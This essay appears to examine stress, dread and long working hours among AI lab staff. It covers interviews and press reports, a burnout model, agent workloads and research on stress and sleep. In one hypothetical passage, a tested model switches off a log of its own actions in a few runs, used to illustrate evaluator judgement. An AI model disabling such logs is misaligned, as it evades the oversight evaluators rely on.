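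At the institute, the tight testing schedule and the models' capabilities probably add to each other's strain, though the schedule would be stressful even if the models were weak. A more capable model gives testers more to examine in the same number of days, and what they find is more alarming. A former researcher there said that specialists in cyber security and in biological and chemical risks were especially shaken. Recent models could find flaws in code that people had missed and generate viruses that don't occur in nature. The researcher said people kept asking whether anything could stop it.

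Neither outlet reported how many people had taken leave. Any organisation with a few hundred staff probably has someone on leave for stress, so the accounts would be more informative if they showed that the rate had risen or was higher than in other public bodies with similar deadlines.

### Losing the work they were good at

Amodei, who once wrote code himself, told the podcast Hard Fork that being good at it was "like a part of my identity" (quoted in Barry, 2026, *AI anxiety is so widespread*). He said that even as one of the people who benefit most from AI systems, he found something "a bit threatening" about them.

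In a post on X on February 2, 2026, Altman described a similar experience on a smaller scale. He had enjoyed building an app with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, until he asked it to suggest new features and found a couple of its ideas better than his own. "I felt a little useless and it was sad," he wrote, according to Axios' *Why AI's biggest champions are feeling "useless" and "sad" over the boom* (2026). His disappointment was about ideas, which many programmers had hoped people would still supply after accepting that AI would write the code.

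Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘I felt a little useless, and it was sad’*, collected angry replies to Altman's post from people who said AI was already destroying their livelihoods. One accused Altman of crying "into a giant pile of money". The anger is understandable, but Altman's wealth also makes his account more informative. When a translator loses her work to AI, she loses her income and her sense of purpose together, and it is hard to tell which loss hurts more. Altman and Amodei are in no danger of poverty, so their discomfort must come from something else.

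People can feel this strain without expecting AGI. Chris Brockett, a veteran Microsoft researcher, told the journalist Cade Metz that on the day he first encountered an early AI program that could do much of what he had spent decades mastering, he went to hospital because he thought he was having a heart attack.

Anthropic employees described the loss in more everyday terms. *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026, quotes comments that staff made in internal discussions and let the company use. One employee described how delegating their work feels on days when everything works: "I can't help but think nothing I do matters." On days when everything breaks, the same employee realises that they no longer know what they have been doing, and so lacks the understanding needed to fix things.

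Another employee missed small favours between colleagues. Asking someone for help with a script used to create a small debt and make the two people a little more aware of each other. Claude's help does neither, so a team can get help faster and still end up less connected. Some of the engineers Anthropic interviewed in 2025 had already noticed the same loss.

The fear that nothing one does matters is stronger than Anthropic's own evidence supports. The company examined 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked various models what they would have done instead. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session turned out, judged Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In another 127 moments, when the researcher's next step had been strong, the models' suggestions were better only about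 20% of the time. Good human judgement was therefore still valuable in spring 2026. But the best model in November 2025 had scored only 51% on the first set, so the employee may have been reacting to the models' improvement.

Hieu Pham, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in February 2026 that he finally felt the "existential threat" of AI. He seems to have worried about a world in which people survive but nobody needs them. NDTV's *OpenAI Employee Quits Due To "Scary" And "Dangerous" Mental Health Toll* quoted the rest of his post, in which he asks what will be left for humans to do once AI "becomes overly good and disrupts everything". Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* presented his remark alongside resignations over safety and ethics, which makes it easy to read as a fear of extinction.

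### Planning a life beyond the forecast

People commit to a degree, a mortgage or a pension for benefits that come years later. Someone who thinks AGI may arrive around 2030 has to guess what those benefits will be worth afterwards, and not knowing the date makes this harder. If she abandons a five-year doctorate and AGI doesn't come until 2045, she has given up a career for nothing. Finishing it is also a risk, because if AGI comes in 2029, she may have spent her last years of useful work preparing for a job that no longer exists.

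Named lab staff have said much less in public about their own plans than about their fears. The closest evidence comes from Sun's interviews, in which she asked researchers what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old with average grades. Almost all of them, whatever their politics, had no idea, because they expected few jobs to be left for such a person. Many would presumably find it just as hard to advise their own children, although their high salaries let them save for more than one possible future.

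Some of the people Sun met also feared that AI would create a "permanent underclass" of people who hadn't built up wealth before it took over most work and would never be able to afterwards. People who believe this think they have only a few years to become financially secure, so taking a holiday or a lower-paid job seems much riskier than it would in an ordinary career.

Therapists have begun to see a milder version of the problem among clients in general. According to The Week, one suggestion is to separate goals from values, because AI may make some career goals unattainable. For example, becoming a professor by 2034 is a goal that depends on universities still hiring people, while caring about teaching is a value that a person can act on in many possible futures. This distinction may help people who expect to lose their jobs to AI, but it offers little to those who expect AI to kill them.

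### Rivals, money and public attention

Hill compared doing AI research to taking part in a war, though he admitted the parallel was tenuous. Companies' valuations had come to depend on how well their language models performed, so a small, temporary improvement could change a company's market value by billions of dollars. Researchers who might once have affected their employer's profits about once a decade now did so routinely, and nothing in their training had prepared them for it.

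The rivalry also deprived researchers of the usual rewards of science. Even a minor trick that improved a model could give a company an advantage over competitors, so companies had reason to keep it secret, and Hill found it very stressful not to know what would become of his own ideas. Large pay rises didn't make up for this. He wrote that sudden wealth can itself cause anxiety, particularly when its causes are outside a person's control and also make the job less enjoyable. Friends told him that frequent departures made things worse, as trusted colleagues left for "enemy" research groups.

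*Reflections on OpenAI*, by a former employee, describes the same pressure at the company. He couldn't tell outsiders in any detail what he was working on, and staff paid close attention to Meta, Google and Anthropic. Some Twitter users ran automated accounts that looked for signs of new features. The stakes felt high both because the company aimed to build AGI and because hundreds of millions of people already relied on its product.

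Altman thinks that AGI makes the rivalry more intense. In an April 2026 post, he tried to explain the "Shakespearean drama" between AI companies by writing "Once you see AGI you can't unsee it", and PC Gamer reported that he compared AGI to the ring of power in *The Lord of the Rings*. If he is right, falling behind a competitor feels worse to people who expect AGI, because they think the winner gains far more than sales. Yet plenty of the rivalry is ordinary business, and executives describe it in terms that the head of almost any technology company could use. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said in Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma* (2026), "If we don't disrupt ourselves, someone else will."

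Coverage of Pham's resignation shows how easily an account of overwork can be confused with one of dread. On February 26, after about seven months at OpenAI, he announced that he was leaving. Chau Anh (2026), in *Vietnamese AI researcher leaves OpenAI due to 'burnout', returns to home country*, quoted him as saying that "the intensive work came with a price" and that he was burnt out. He wrote that he was proud of helping to create extremely intelligent entities, and he didn't blame AGI for his condition. SBS, however, reported him as writing that building something extremely intelligent comes at a price. The wording could have changed at any stage of quotation or translation, but in SBS's version the strain comes from what he built instead of how hard he worked.

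Raj Dabre, a senior research scientist at Google Research Australia, responded to Pham's announcement by saying that "operating at the frontier is no joke", according to TelecomLive's *Indian Google scientist backs OpenAI techie who quit over mental health*. He too was talking about pressure at work.

Public interest in AI makes it harder to recover from that pressure. At a friend's 40th birthday party, Hill was unwell and trying not to think about AI, but guests formed a small queue to ask him about it. He had stopped watching the news to avoid anxiety, then found AI in the advertisements during football matches. The attention became dangerous for Altman in April 2026, when someone attacked his home with a Molotov cocktail and, two days later, someone else shot at the house, Axios reported. Within hours of the first attack, Altman published a post calling fear and anxiety about AI "justified".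 Other people's expectations of AGI can therefore strain even staff who don't share them.

### Excitement, purpose and calm

Hassabis describes the same race very differently. "I'm basically doing everything I ever dreamed of," he said in a podcast at the end of 2025, according to StationLM's summary, *The Future of Intelligence with Demis Hassabis (Co-founder and CEO of DeepMind)*. In a transcript by Versolexis, he says that his field seemed to have packed ten years into one. He told Fortune (2026) that he sleeps little and comes "alive at about 1 a.m.", when he does his deepest scientific thinking.

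Demis Hassabis wants to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else, so a faster pace brings him closer to what he has wanted since he founded DeepMind. He also has a great deal of control over his work. An employee who is awake at 1 a.m. because a manager moved a deadline could feel very differently about working at that hour.

Others are attracted by what AI could do for people. In a talk on OpenAI's forum, the company's chief futurist, who has also worked on international security and new kinds of AI risk, described a constant sense of how much the technology could help. He imagined a world in which automation meets everyone's basic material needs. Someone who expects that world has reason to welcome a short timeline, because a delay would leave those needs unmet for longer.

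Excitement also comes from daily work. One Anthropic employee was impressed by a research result that Claude had produced in a day or two with little help, and concluded, "The future is now." Another hadn't written any code for about five months and called the change a crazy adventure.

Several people who describe distress also describe positive feelings. Clark ended his speech about fear by saying that he felt joy and optimism because so many people were paying attention to the problem. Pham was proud of his work and called his time at OpenAI and xAI a once-in-a-lifetime experience. Hill still thought AI research was a wonderful profession.

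By July 2026 Altman sounded calmer. Fortune (2026) reported that he said on the *Relentless* podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity", meaning the arrival of AI that surpasses humans. He added that this wasn't the end of the world. A decade earlier, he and his colleagues had discussed superintelligence over lunch without expecting to live to see it. He may have become used to the idea as each step passed and ordinary life went on. That would make his days easier, but his calm would be little evidence of how dangerous the next step is.

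A few people are calm about the prospect of machines taking over, for reasons that would alarm many of their colleagues. Sun met influential people in AI who didn't mind whether humans or machines ended up running society. One was more interested in what AI systems would do with each other in a thousand years than in what would happen to people next year. Sun doubted that this view was common inside the labs.

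### When dread distorts thinking

Clark writes in *Eschatological AI Policy; Virology weapon test; $50m for distributed training* that many people go into AI policy because they literally believe AI could end the world. Someone who chose a career out of fear will find it hard to question that fear without also questioning the career.

Anna Salamon and Valentine, who both write on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, have argued that dread can make people worse at thinking about the problem they fear. In July 2022 Salamon wrote *What should you change in response to an "emergency"? And AI risk* about people who had put parts of their normal lives on hold because of AI. She argued that it can make sense to give up sleep, exercise and leisure during a short emergency, because people can recover afterwards. In an emergency that lasts for years, they run out of energy before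 it ends. They may also lose the spare attention and curiosity they need to find new ideas. This matters especially for AI safety because nobody yet has a complete solution that people could carry out simply by working harder.

Valentine went further that November in *Here's the exit*. The body's emergency response is useful when survival depends on acting within minutes. Valentine argued that people whose bodies stay in that state because of AI aren't seeing their situation accurately, and that their fear may have come before their reasons for it. Valentine advised them to calm their bodies first and think about AI afterwards.

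Both arguments rest on what the writers noticed in themselves and the people around them, not on measurements. Valentine's argument is also limited because a person who was anxious long before she heard of AGI may still be right about the risk. Clark sees the opposite danger, that people who badly want to feel safe can misjudge the evidence. He compares people who dismiss powerful AI as just a tool to someone who sees a shape in a dark bedroom and insists that it's only a pile of clothes.

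Dread can also affect how people treat each other. According to Kommersant, a former employee of the AI Security Institute told the Financial Times that believing you are working on the world's most important problem can lead to a very stressful and sometimes toxic culture and management style. A manager who thinks everyone's survival depends on the next test can justify almost any demand on her staff, and an employee who shares that belief will find it hard to refuse.

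### Why testimony can't show how common this is

The accounts above don't show how common severe distress is at the frontier labs. Suppose the labs employed 10,000 people in total. If 1% were badly distressed, those 100 people would be more than enough to supply all the accounts. The public accounts might look much the same if the share were 30%, because few people write about their mental health online or talk to reporters about it.

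The same few people also appear repeatedly. American, Indian, Vietnamese and Korean outlets covered Pham's story, but it is one man's experience. Altman alone supplied examples of sleeplessness, sadness, anxiety and reassurance within a single year. Resignations such as those of Coxon and Mrinank Sharma, another Anthropic researcher, attract far more attention than a contented colleague's decision to stay. SBS cited a Financial Times count of more than 12 senior researchers who, over a two-year period, had left OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind after expressing concerns about safety. It is impossible to say whether that is a lot without knowing how many senior researchers left for other reasons or stayed despite similar concerns.

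Social pressure probably hides some of the fear. According to Sun, "doomer" has become the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley, and an ambitious young engineer has good reason to avoid it. Clark noticed that even at a conference about the future of AI, people had said relatively little about how they felt, though he was sure everyone there was anxious, excited and worried.

Executives may exaggerate their distress in public for commercial reasons. Lichtenberg drew on the work of Peter Cappelli, a management professor at Wharton, to warn that executives who say AI's brilliance makes them sad are also promoting their products. Cappelli's quoted remark was more general. He said that people who make technology describe what is possible and don't think about what is practical. Altman may well have felt sad about Codex, but in his post he was also telling millions of potential customers that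 it had better ideas than he did. The same caution applies to happy statements from executives who need to recruit staff and raise money.

Claims about the typical employee are also hard to check. Axios wrote in February 2026 that most people at AI companies remained confident they could steer the technology without damaging society or causing big job losses, but it cited no survey. Candice Thompson, a therapist in Silicon Valley, told the New York Times that discussing fears about AI had become a regular part of her workday, according to The Week. But her clients are people who sought help, and some don't work in technology.

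People's views of strain can also change quickly. Pham wrote that he used to scoff at the kind of deterioration he later experienced. If someone had asked him about stress back then, he might have sincerely said that the problem was exaggerated.

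## How short timelines become long hours

Someone who expects AGI in two years can argue herself into an 80-hour week. She believes that work done before AGI arrives matters far more than work done afterwards, perhaps because the first company to build it will dominate the industry, or because its developers will get only one chance to make it safe. She has about 100 weeks left, so each week is 1% of the time in which her work can count. If she expected AGI in 20 years, a week would be only 0.1%, so taking a weekend off now seems to sacrifice ten times as much. Rest also seems less useful, because it preserves health and energy that she would mostly need after AGI arrives, so she decides to recover later.

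The percentages make the argument persuasive but give it little support, because an extra hour gets the same amount done whether 100 weeks remain or 1,000. A short timeline matters because it reduces the work lost to exhaustion. A person who burns out a month before AGI arrives loses only one month of useful work. The argument therefore depends on the deadline being real. If two years pass without AGI and she still expects it in another two, she is more tired than before, yet every step of the argument seems to apply again.

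In *The Pulse #142*, a newsletter for software engineers, Orosz (2025) asked whether exhausting schedules meant to last a few months could continue for years. Anna Salamon's 2022 warning about long emergencies in AI safety also applies to these schedules.

### What is known about hours

In October 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that top researchers and executives at Silicon Valley's biggest AI labs regularly worked 80 to 100 hours a week. *AI workers are putting in 100-hour weeks in tech arms race* (Olson and Bobrowsky, 2025) described them as pursuing "systems with superhuman intelligence". Josh Batson, a research scientist at Anthropic, told the newspaper, "We're basically trying to speedrun 20 years of scientific progress in two years", according to PYMNTS's *100-Hour Workweeks Become the Norm for AI Teams*. His remark sounds like the sprint argument, but interest in the work may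 also explain the hours. He called AI the most interesting scientific question in the world, and people work long hours on interesting questions even without a deadline.

Higher figures appeared in August 2026 in BBC interviews with current and former employees, which TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs* summarised. Some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic said major development pushes could last for weeks and take more than 90 hours a week. Neither company responded to the BBC's requests for comment.

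One former technical employee of OpenAI described working at least 70 hours most weeks, including weekends spent catching up or checking that nothing had broken. The employee also described regular "crisis meetings" and harsh performance reviews that could lead to sudden layoffs. The same person now works 50 to 60 hours a week at another AI startup, except before releases. Changing employers probably doesn't change someone's view of AGI much, so at least 10 of the 70 hours seem to have been due to working at OpenAI, though this is only one person's experience.

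Wired reported in late June 2025 that OpenAI would largely shut down for a week so that employees could recharge, after staff had been working up to 80 hours a week. Meta was trying to hire OpenAI's researchers at the time, so the week off may also have been meant to persuade people to stay. A week of rest helps people recover, but they will soon be tired again if they return to the same workload.

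None of these reports gives the average working week at a lab. The Wall Street Journal's figures cover top researchers and executives, and the BBC's highest figures cover temporary, intense pushes. Employees also estimated their own hours, and their memories of an exhausting month may be inaccurate. A lab where everyone worked 50 hours a week except for two brutal months a year could produce the same quotes as one where 80 hours was normal.

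Employers have also begun to use AGI to justify long hours. Orosz quoted job descriptions from Lovable, a startup whose product builds apps from written instructions: "Candidates must thrive under high urgency, with AGI timelines approaching." He wrote that many people in the industry expect the first companies with AGI to dominate it, which would mean "game over" for most others. He thought this prediction was too simple but that it drove many founders. Lovable isn't trying to build AGI itself, so the deadline it refers to depends on other companies' progress. The job descriptions are evidence that Lovable thinks mentioning AGI will attract or select the right applicants, but not that anyone there works late because of it.

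### A sprint compared with a sustainable schedule

Long hours only help if they produce more work. In a 2014 study, the economist John Pencavel reanalysed records of British munitions workers from the First World War. Up to about 49 hours a week, their output rose in proportion to their hours. Beyond that, each extra hour added less, and people who worked 70 hours produced little more than people who worked 56. The pattern may differ for AI researchers, since a programmer absorbed in a problem may tire more slowly than a factory worker, or make more serious mistakes when tired.

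The following example is illustrative. Its numbers are invented, and the method matters more than the totals. It compares one person on two schedules until AGI arrives, under these assumptions:

- The sustainable schedule is 45 hours a week, and the sprint is 80.
- The first 50 hours of a week count in full and each further hour counts half. The sprint therefore yields as much as 65 full hours, or 1.44 times the sustainable output.
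- At the end of each month, the chance of burning out is 5% on the sprint and 0.5% on the sustainable schedule.
- A person who burns out produces nothing for the rest of the period, and nobody replaces her.
- Work is equally valuable whenever she does it before AGI arrives and worthless afterwards.

Her expected total is *r* × (1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ) / *p*, where *r* is monthly output, *p* is the monthly chance of burnout and *n* is the number of months. The unit in the table is one month of uninterrupted work on the sustainable schedule.

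| Time until AGI | Sprint | Sustainable schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 7.7 | 5.9 |
| 24 months | 20.5 | 22.7 |
| 60 months | 27.6 | 51.9 |

The sprint is better than the sustainable schedule for the first 18 months and worse after that. The sprinter has a 95% chance of burning out within five years.

She can calculate correctly each time and still lose output if the deadline keeps moving. Suppose she always believes that AGI is six months away. According to the first row, she should sprint. After six months without AGI, she repeats the calculation and gets the same answer. After ten such sprints she is at the bottom row, having produced little more than half of what she could have.

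She can plan better by treating the date as uncertain. If AGI is either six months or five years away and she has to choose one schedule for the whole period, sprinting gains her 1.7 months of output on the short timeline and loses her 24.4 on the long one. She would have to be about 93% sure of the short timeline to justify sprinting. If she could reliably return to 45 hours after six months, the threshold would fall to about 85%, still far more confidence than most forecasters have in any date.

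Someone with short timelines could object that work is worth more when AGI is near. A safety researcher might think that one finding could decide what happens if AGI arrives in six months, but that someone else would make the same discovery anyway if it arrives in five years. That is a serious reason to work harder, but if she thought the two dates equally likely and could not change her schedule later, her work would have to be about 14 times as valuable if AGI arrived in six months as if it arrived in five years for the sprint to be the better choice.

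These results depend heavily on the assumption that burnout is permanent. If everyone who burned out recovered after six months and went back to the same schedule, the sprint would produce more in all three rows. However, the example also assumes more output from long hours than Pencavel's results suggest. If an 80-hour week produced only as much as a 56-hour week and burnout were permanent, the sustainable schedule would overtake the sprint in the ninth month. With the lower output and recovery after six months, it would still overtake the sprint within a year. A lab deciding how hard to push people would therefore need to know how much they produce in their last 20 hours each week and how long they take to recover from burnout.

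The example also leaves out differences in the quality of output and the effect on teamwork, since one exhausted engineer can delay ten others. Fatigue may affect judgement too. Nathan Lambert, who trains open AI models called Olmo, wrote in Interconnects' *Burning out* that he got worse at spotting technical dead ends as he became more burned out.

### How agents change the load

AI agents should in principle allow people to work less. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers from inside and outside the company, draws on its personnel records, AI usage and calendars. By August 2026, the agents that employees directed were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Financial Express reported that the ratio was 19 to one in the research organisation.

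The rise in the ratio from one to six between March, when agent hours first exceeded human hours, and August partly reflects a change in which agents were counted. As quoted in Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, the March comparison includes both interactive agents, which employees direct as they go, and autonomous ones. The August ratio includes only interactive agents, so total agent time that month was presumably even higher.

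According to Financial Express, engineering and research employees would need an estimated 424 hours a week to read the full output of their interactive sessions with these agents, and a week has only 168 hours. The estimate was 43 hours for finance and accounting and 35 for sales. Wilmers and colleagues' own summary puts the reading time for non-technical staff lower, at half their working week, so the precise figures deserve some caution. But even if the engineering figure were twice too high, the reading would still take more hours than a week has, so engineers have to choose what to check.

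Agents speed up writing much more than they speed up review, so faster production can leave a person with more to check. Suppose, again with invented times, that an engineer finishes 10 code changes a week, and each takes her three hours to write and half an hour to check. She works 35 hours. Code changes per engineer at Anthropic rose by a factor of 5.1 between December 2025 and May 2026. If she matches that increase, she finishes 51 changes a week. If she spends 15 minutes instructing an agent on each one and still needs half an hour to check it, she works just over 38 hours and spends more than 25 of them checking, up from five. Each change takes her less time, but her week is longer and contains much less of the work she may have enjoyed.

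She could save time by checking less. Wilmers and colleagues found no significant difference between AI-written and human-written code in how often engineers later deleted or reversed it. But five times as much code with the same error rate contains five times as many errors.

Employees have responded by building tools to monitor and coordinate their agents. This "meta-work" rose from 10% of interactive Claude sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. One engineer compared the job to facing "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention", according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*.

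Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, also reported that the median Anthropic employee spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. Anthropic's rapid growth may explain some of this, since people in larger companies usually have more colleagues to consult. Meeting time rose by 16% among technical staff who don't manage anyone, so hiring more managers and salespeople doesn't fully explain the increase. The extra meetings may not have lengthened anyone's week, however, if they replaced hours that engineers used to spend writing code.

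Agents also make rest feel more wasteful. In interactive Claude sessions, the agent spends about 80% of the time waiting for a person to reply. An engineer who goes to lunch knows that several agents may stop until she returns, and that she can restart them from her phone. Transformer's *AI power users can't stop grinding* quotes Jack Clark writing that the sense of potential work "gnaws at me". He has set research agents to work before going on hikes, playing with his toddler and napping in the back of an Uber, and he planned to build others that would hand out work while he slept. If he also thinks little time remains before AGI, he has a second reason to feel guilty about an idle hour.

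The same pressure exists in companies that aren't trying to build AGI. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, spent eight months observing about 200 employees at an American technology company where using AI was voluntary. People took on tasks outside their own jobs, and engineers had to fix code that colleagues had produced with AI. Many employees sent a "quick last prompt" before a break. As they worked faster, others expected more of them, so they relied on AI even more to keep up. The findings are preliminary and come from one company, but they suggest that using AI can lengthen hours regardless of what people believe about the future.

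Data from a wider range of workplaces show a similar pattern. Fortune (2026) reported figures from ActivTrak, which tracks how people use their computers at work. The average uninterrupted work session had become 9% shorter, although AI was supposed to free time for concentration. This continued a three-year decline, so AI may not have started it.

Some people enjoy the extra work. Nat Eliason, who uses an AI agent to build software companies, wrote, "I have NEVER worked this hard, nor had this much fun with work." At Anthropic, non-technical employees said they were doing more of the strategic parts of their jobs, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older*. In the job demands-resources model, more interesting work and more control could offset some of the load. That would depend on whether an employee can leave her agents idle without falling behind her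 colleagues.

### Would competition produce the same hours anyway?

Most of the evidence above would look the same if nobody in the industry believed in AGI. Years before ChatGPT existed, Chinese technology companies made the "996" schedule famous, which runs from 9am to 9pm, six days a week. Orosz found similar hours at Icon, which makes advertisements with AI. Its founder wanted employees "with no life" and saw no reason to limit the working week to six days. A retired software engineer told Orosz that her generation had worked similar hours in the 1970s, when computers were new and exciting. She remembered eating burgers at seven in the morning after a night of system crashes.

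Money can also create a short timeline. Orosz pointed out that few people would work 80 hours a week indefinitely for less than an ordinary job pays, but many would do it for one to three years in return for $10 million. Much like someone who expects AGI in 2028, a person who accepts that offer plans to work as hard as she can until a certain date and then rest, but her date is the day she can sell her shares. In October 2026 Anthropic was preparing to go public, which gave many of its employees a financial reason to stay and work hard whatever they thought about AGI.

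Rivals and managers set other deadlines. Several researchers told the Wall Street Journal that they had become multimillionaires but had no time to enjoy it, at a time when Meta was offering huge sums to recruit people like them. TechSpot reported that workers at Meta described being "drafted" onto AI teams with little warning and little choice except to resign. The workers' own AGI timelines could hardly have affected the decision to move them. Amin Shali, a former Google engineer, told the BBC that Google had moved processors and memory to AI projects, and that the resulting failures in other systems often forced engineers who weren't building AI to work through the night.

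Lambert feels enormous urgency but does not expect AGI to end the race. He described a closing window in which a team could still compete at the frontier, because each new model demands more people, computing power and coordinated work than the last. A team could miss that window even if AGI never came. He compared the job to his years on a championship university rowing team. But he rejected the idea that researchers would reach AGI and then "all pack it up and go home", and concluded that "AI progress is a long-haul now".

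Competition and the expectation of AGI overlap as explanations, though. Investors and executives may spend so much on researchers and computers because they expect AGI soon, and that spending creates the deadlines their employees face. In that case, the beliefs of a few hundred people could determine the hours of thousands who don't share them, and controlling for competition would also remove much of the effect of expecting AGI. Still, ordinary competition is the better-supported explanation for the long hours. Belief in AGI may matter more for how hard people find it to stop, especially once they have enough money to leave.

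### Telling the two apart

A first test of whether short timelines lengthen hours would be to compare colleagues who face the same deadline but have different timelines. But ambitious people may be drawn to both short timelines and long hours, so following the same people as their forecasts change would be more convincing. The AI Futures Project's revision of November 10 offers one opportunity. If engineers whose own timelines shortened that month worked more in the following weeks, and colleagues facing the same deadlines didn't, competition could not easily explain the difference.

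Working hours in the days after a share sale would test whether employees work long hours for money. People who were mainly working for the money should slow down or leave once they can sell, while people trying to influence AGI should keep going, unless they are already too exhausted. Similarly, comparing hours before and after a cancelled launch would show how much of the work came from the release schedule. A lab would need records of working time for either test, because employees who know that a sale is meant to reveal their motives may report their hours differently.

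Government testers are a useful comparison because they don't receive shares in the labs whose models they examine. If they worked as many hours as lab staff, money would be a less likely cause of the long hours. But their deadlines still depend on when the labs want to release models, so this comparison wouldn't rule out competition between labs as a cause.

Researchers could also ask people what else they have given up, since people can work the same hours for different reasons. Someone who works 80 hours a week to become rich would probably save most of what she earns, whereas someone who does so because she expects AGI to transform the economy in 2028 might stop paying into a pension.

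## What stress and fatigue do to judgement

Long hours and dread matter for AI safety mainly through the decisions that tired or frightened people make. Stress and lack of sleep impair some kinds of thinking, but their effects on decisions vary in size and sometimes in direction. The strongest experiments are short, because researchers can stress volunteers for half an hour or cut their sleep for two weeks but cannot ethically stress them for years. Evidence on long-term strain is therefore mostly correlational.

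An evaluator at a frontier lab might be testing a model eight days before its planned release and find that it switched off a log of its actions in 3 of 200 runs. To judge whether this is alarming, she has to keep the details of many runs in mind, consider explanations other than the obvious one and resist the habit of marking the test as passed. Someone then has to weigh a small chance of serious harm against the drawbacks of a delay and decide whether the model is ready.

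### Stress that lasts minutes

In a typical stress experiment, volunteers give a speech about their qualifications and then do difficult arithmetic in front of a stern panel. *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas, 2016) combined 51 studies of short-term stress, with 2,486 participants in total. In the table, g is the difference between the average scores of the stressed and unstressed groups, in standard deviations. The last column converts g into a probability, assuming that scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width. If stress had no effect, the probability would be 50%.

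| What the test measures | Effect of stress (g) | Chance that a stressed person does worse than an unstressed one |
|---|---|---|
| Holding and updating information (working memory) | −0.20 | 56% |
| Working memory when there is a lot to hold | −0.30 | 58% |
| Switching between rules or ways of thinking | −0.30 | 58% |
| Ignoring distractions | −0.21 | 56% |
| Stopping an automatic response | +0.30 | 42% |

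These effects are small. Stress harmed working memory most when people had a lot to remember, and made no clear difference when they had little. This could matter for the evaluator, who has many runs to compare. Stress might also make her slower to think of a second explanation for the missing log, but the evidence that stress impairs switching comes from only six studies with 280 people.

The improvement in the last row could help her avoid passing the test out of habit. However, Dang (2017) argued in a commentary on the meta-analysis that the team had misclassified many of the tests. Shields (2017) replied that earlier research supported the original classification.

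Stress impaired working memory more when it was more severe and when more time had passed since it began. An evaluator may therefore still be thinking less clearly some time after an upsetting meeting.

Katrin Starcke and Matthias Brand conducted a 2016 meta-analysis of decisions under stress, covering 32 data sets from 1,829 people. They found that stress made choices slightly riskier and worse on average (0.17 standard deviations). The effect was 0.26 on tasks where chasing rewards was a losing strategy and close to zero on other tasks.

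Other experiments differ on the direction of the effect. Parslow and Rose (2022), in *Stress and risk*, listed 16 similar studies. Five found no significant effect, five found more risk-taking in at least some participants, and three found more caution. The other three found both, depending on the participant's sex, the timing or the size of the risk. According to *Risky Decision Making Under Stressful Conditions*, some studies found that stress makes men bolder and women more careful, while others found that it makes men more careful or affects both sexes alike. Parslow and Rose's own experiment, which had 194 participants and a plan registered in advance, found no overall change in attitudes to risk.

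Parslow and Rose also explained how careless mistakes can look like a change in attitude to risk. Suppose two people have the same taste for risk, but one sometimes picks a lottery she doesn't want. If she usually prefers the riskier lottery, most of her mistakes will be safe choices, and an experimenter who counts safe choices will conclude that she is the more cautious of the two.

The same illusion could occur at an AI company. If 95 of 100 test results are harmless and an exhausted evaluator misjudges one result in ten at random, she will raise nine or ten false alarms. Her colleagues may think she is unusually careful, even though she misses a tenth of the real problems.

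*Making decisions immediately post-stress* (2025) reported that people made fewer risky choices just after stress, and suggested that they may have been avoiding effort. The safe option always paid out, so choosing it took less thought than comparing odds. Porcelli and Delgado (2017), in *Stress and Decision Making*, described research in which stress made people rely more on habit. A few days before a launch, the easiest and most habitual course is usually to carry on, because a delay requires someone to collect evidence and persuade colleagues. Stress could therefore make lab staff more reckless, through the same tendency that may have made the experiment's participants cautious.

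Stress doesn't seem to make people generally impatient. *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting* (Forbes, Nitschke and colleagues, 2024) combined 11 studies of choices such as €20 now or €40 in a month. This is only weak evidence against the idea that stressed executives will put an early launch ahead of long-term safety, because the volunteers were just choosing when to receive money themselves, whereas a release can harm people who had no part in the decision.

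Dread about AGI lasts longer than nervousness before a speech, and it may make people more careful. Across 68 groups totalling 9,544 people, fear had a small to moderate correlation (0.22) with taking fewer risks and rating risks as higher. *Stress Induces Contextual Blindness in Lotteries and Coordination Games* cites an experiment in which eight days of stress made volunteers more averse to risk than a single episode did, though the stress came from a hormone they took and not from a real threat. Fear might therefore make the evaluator more likely to treat the disabled log as alarming. If she raises too many false alarms, her colleagues may stop listening to her.

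### Weeks of short sleep

Sleep experiments come closer to working life because they last longer. *The Cumulative Cost of Additional Wakefulness* (Van Dongen et al., 2003) reports an experiment on 48 healthy adults. Most were randomly assigned to four, six or eight hours in bed for 14 nights in a laboratory, while the others went without sleep for three nights. On short sleep, people's attention and working memory got worse as the days passed. The random assignment makes this good evidence that lack of sleep caused the decline.

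Its abstract says that sleeping six hours or less a night did as much harm as up to two nights without sleep. Soon's *What Do Two Weeks of Six-Hour Nights Do to Performance?* points out that only the group sleeping four hours a night did as badly as people who had gone two nights without sleep. After two weeks, the six-hour group did about as badly on tests of attention and working memory as people who had missed one night's sleep, which is still a considerable handicap for someone who thinks she is sleeping almost normally.

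Participants were largely unaware that they were getting worse. Other studies support this finding, with some qualification. The young men in *Differential Kinetics in Alteration and Recovery of Cognitive Processes* did notice that they were sleepier after four days of restricted sleep, when their morning rating on a nine-point scale had risen from 3.3 to 5.4. But their average rating for the whole day was 4.7 on both the fourth day and the seventh.

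*Self-Reported Sleepiness after 2, 4, and 7 Consecutive Night Shifts* found a similar gap among 73 Danish police officers. The officers had lost about three hours of sleep after two night shifts and more than eight hours after seven, yet they reported being no sleepier after the seventh shift than after the second. An evaluator who says she feels fine after a month of short nights may be honest and still be wrong about her performance.

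Van Dongen and colleagues also estimated that lapses of attention increase with the total time people spend awake beyond about 15.8 hours a day. Someone who sleeps six hours a night is awake for 18 hours a day, 2.2 hours over that limit, which adds up to about 30 hours in two weeks.

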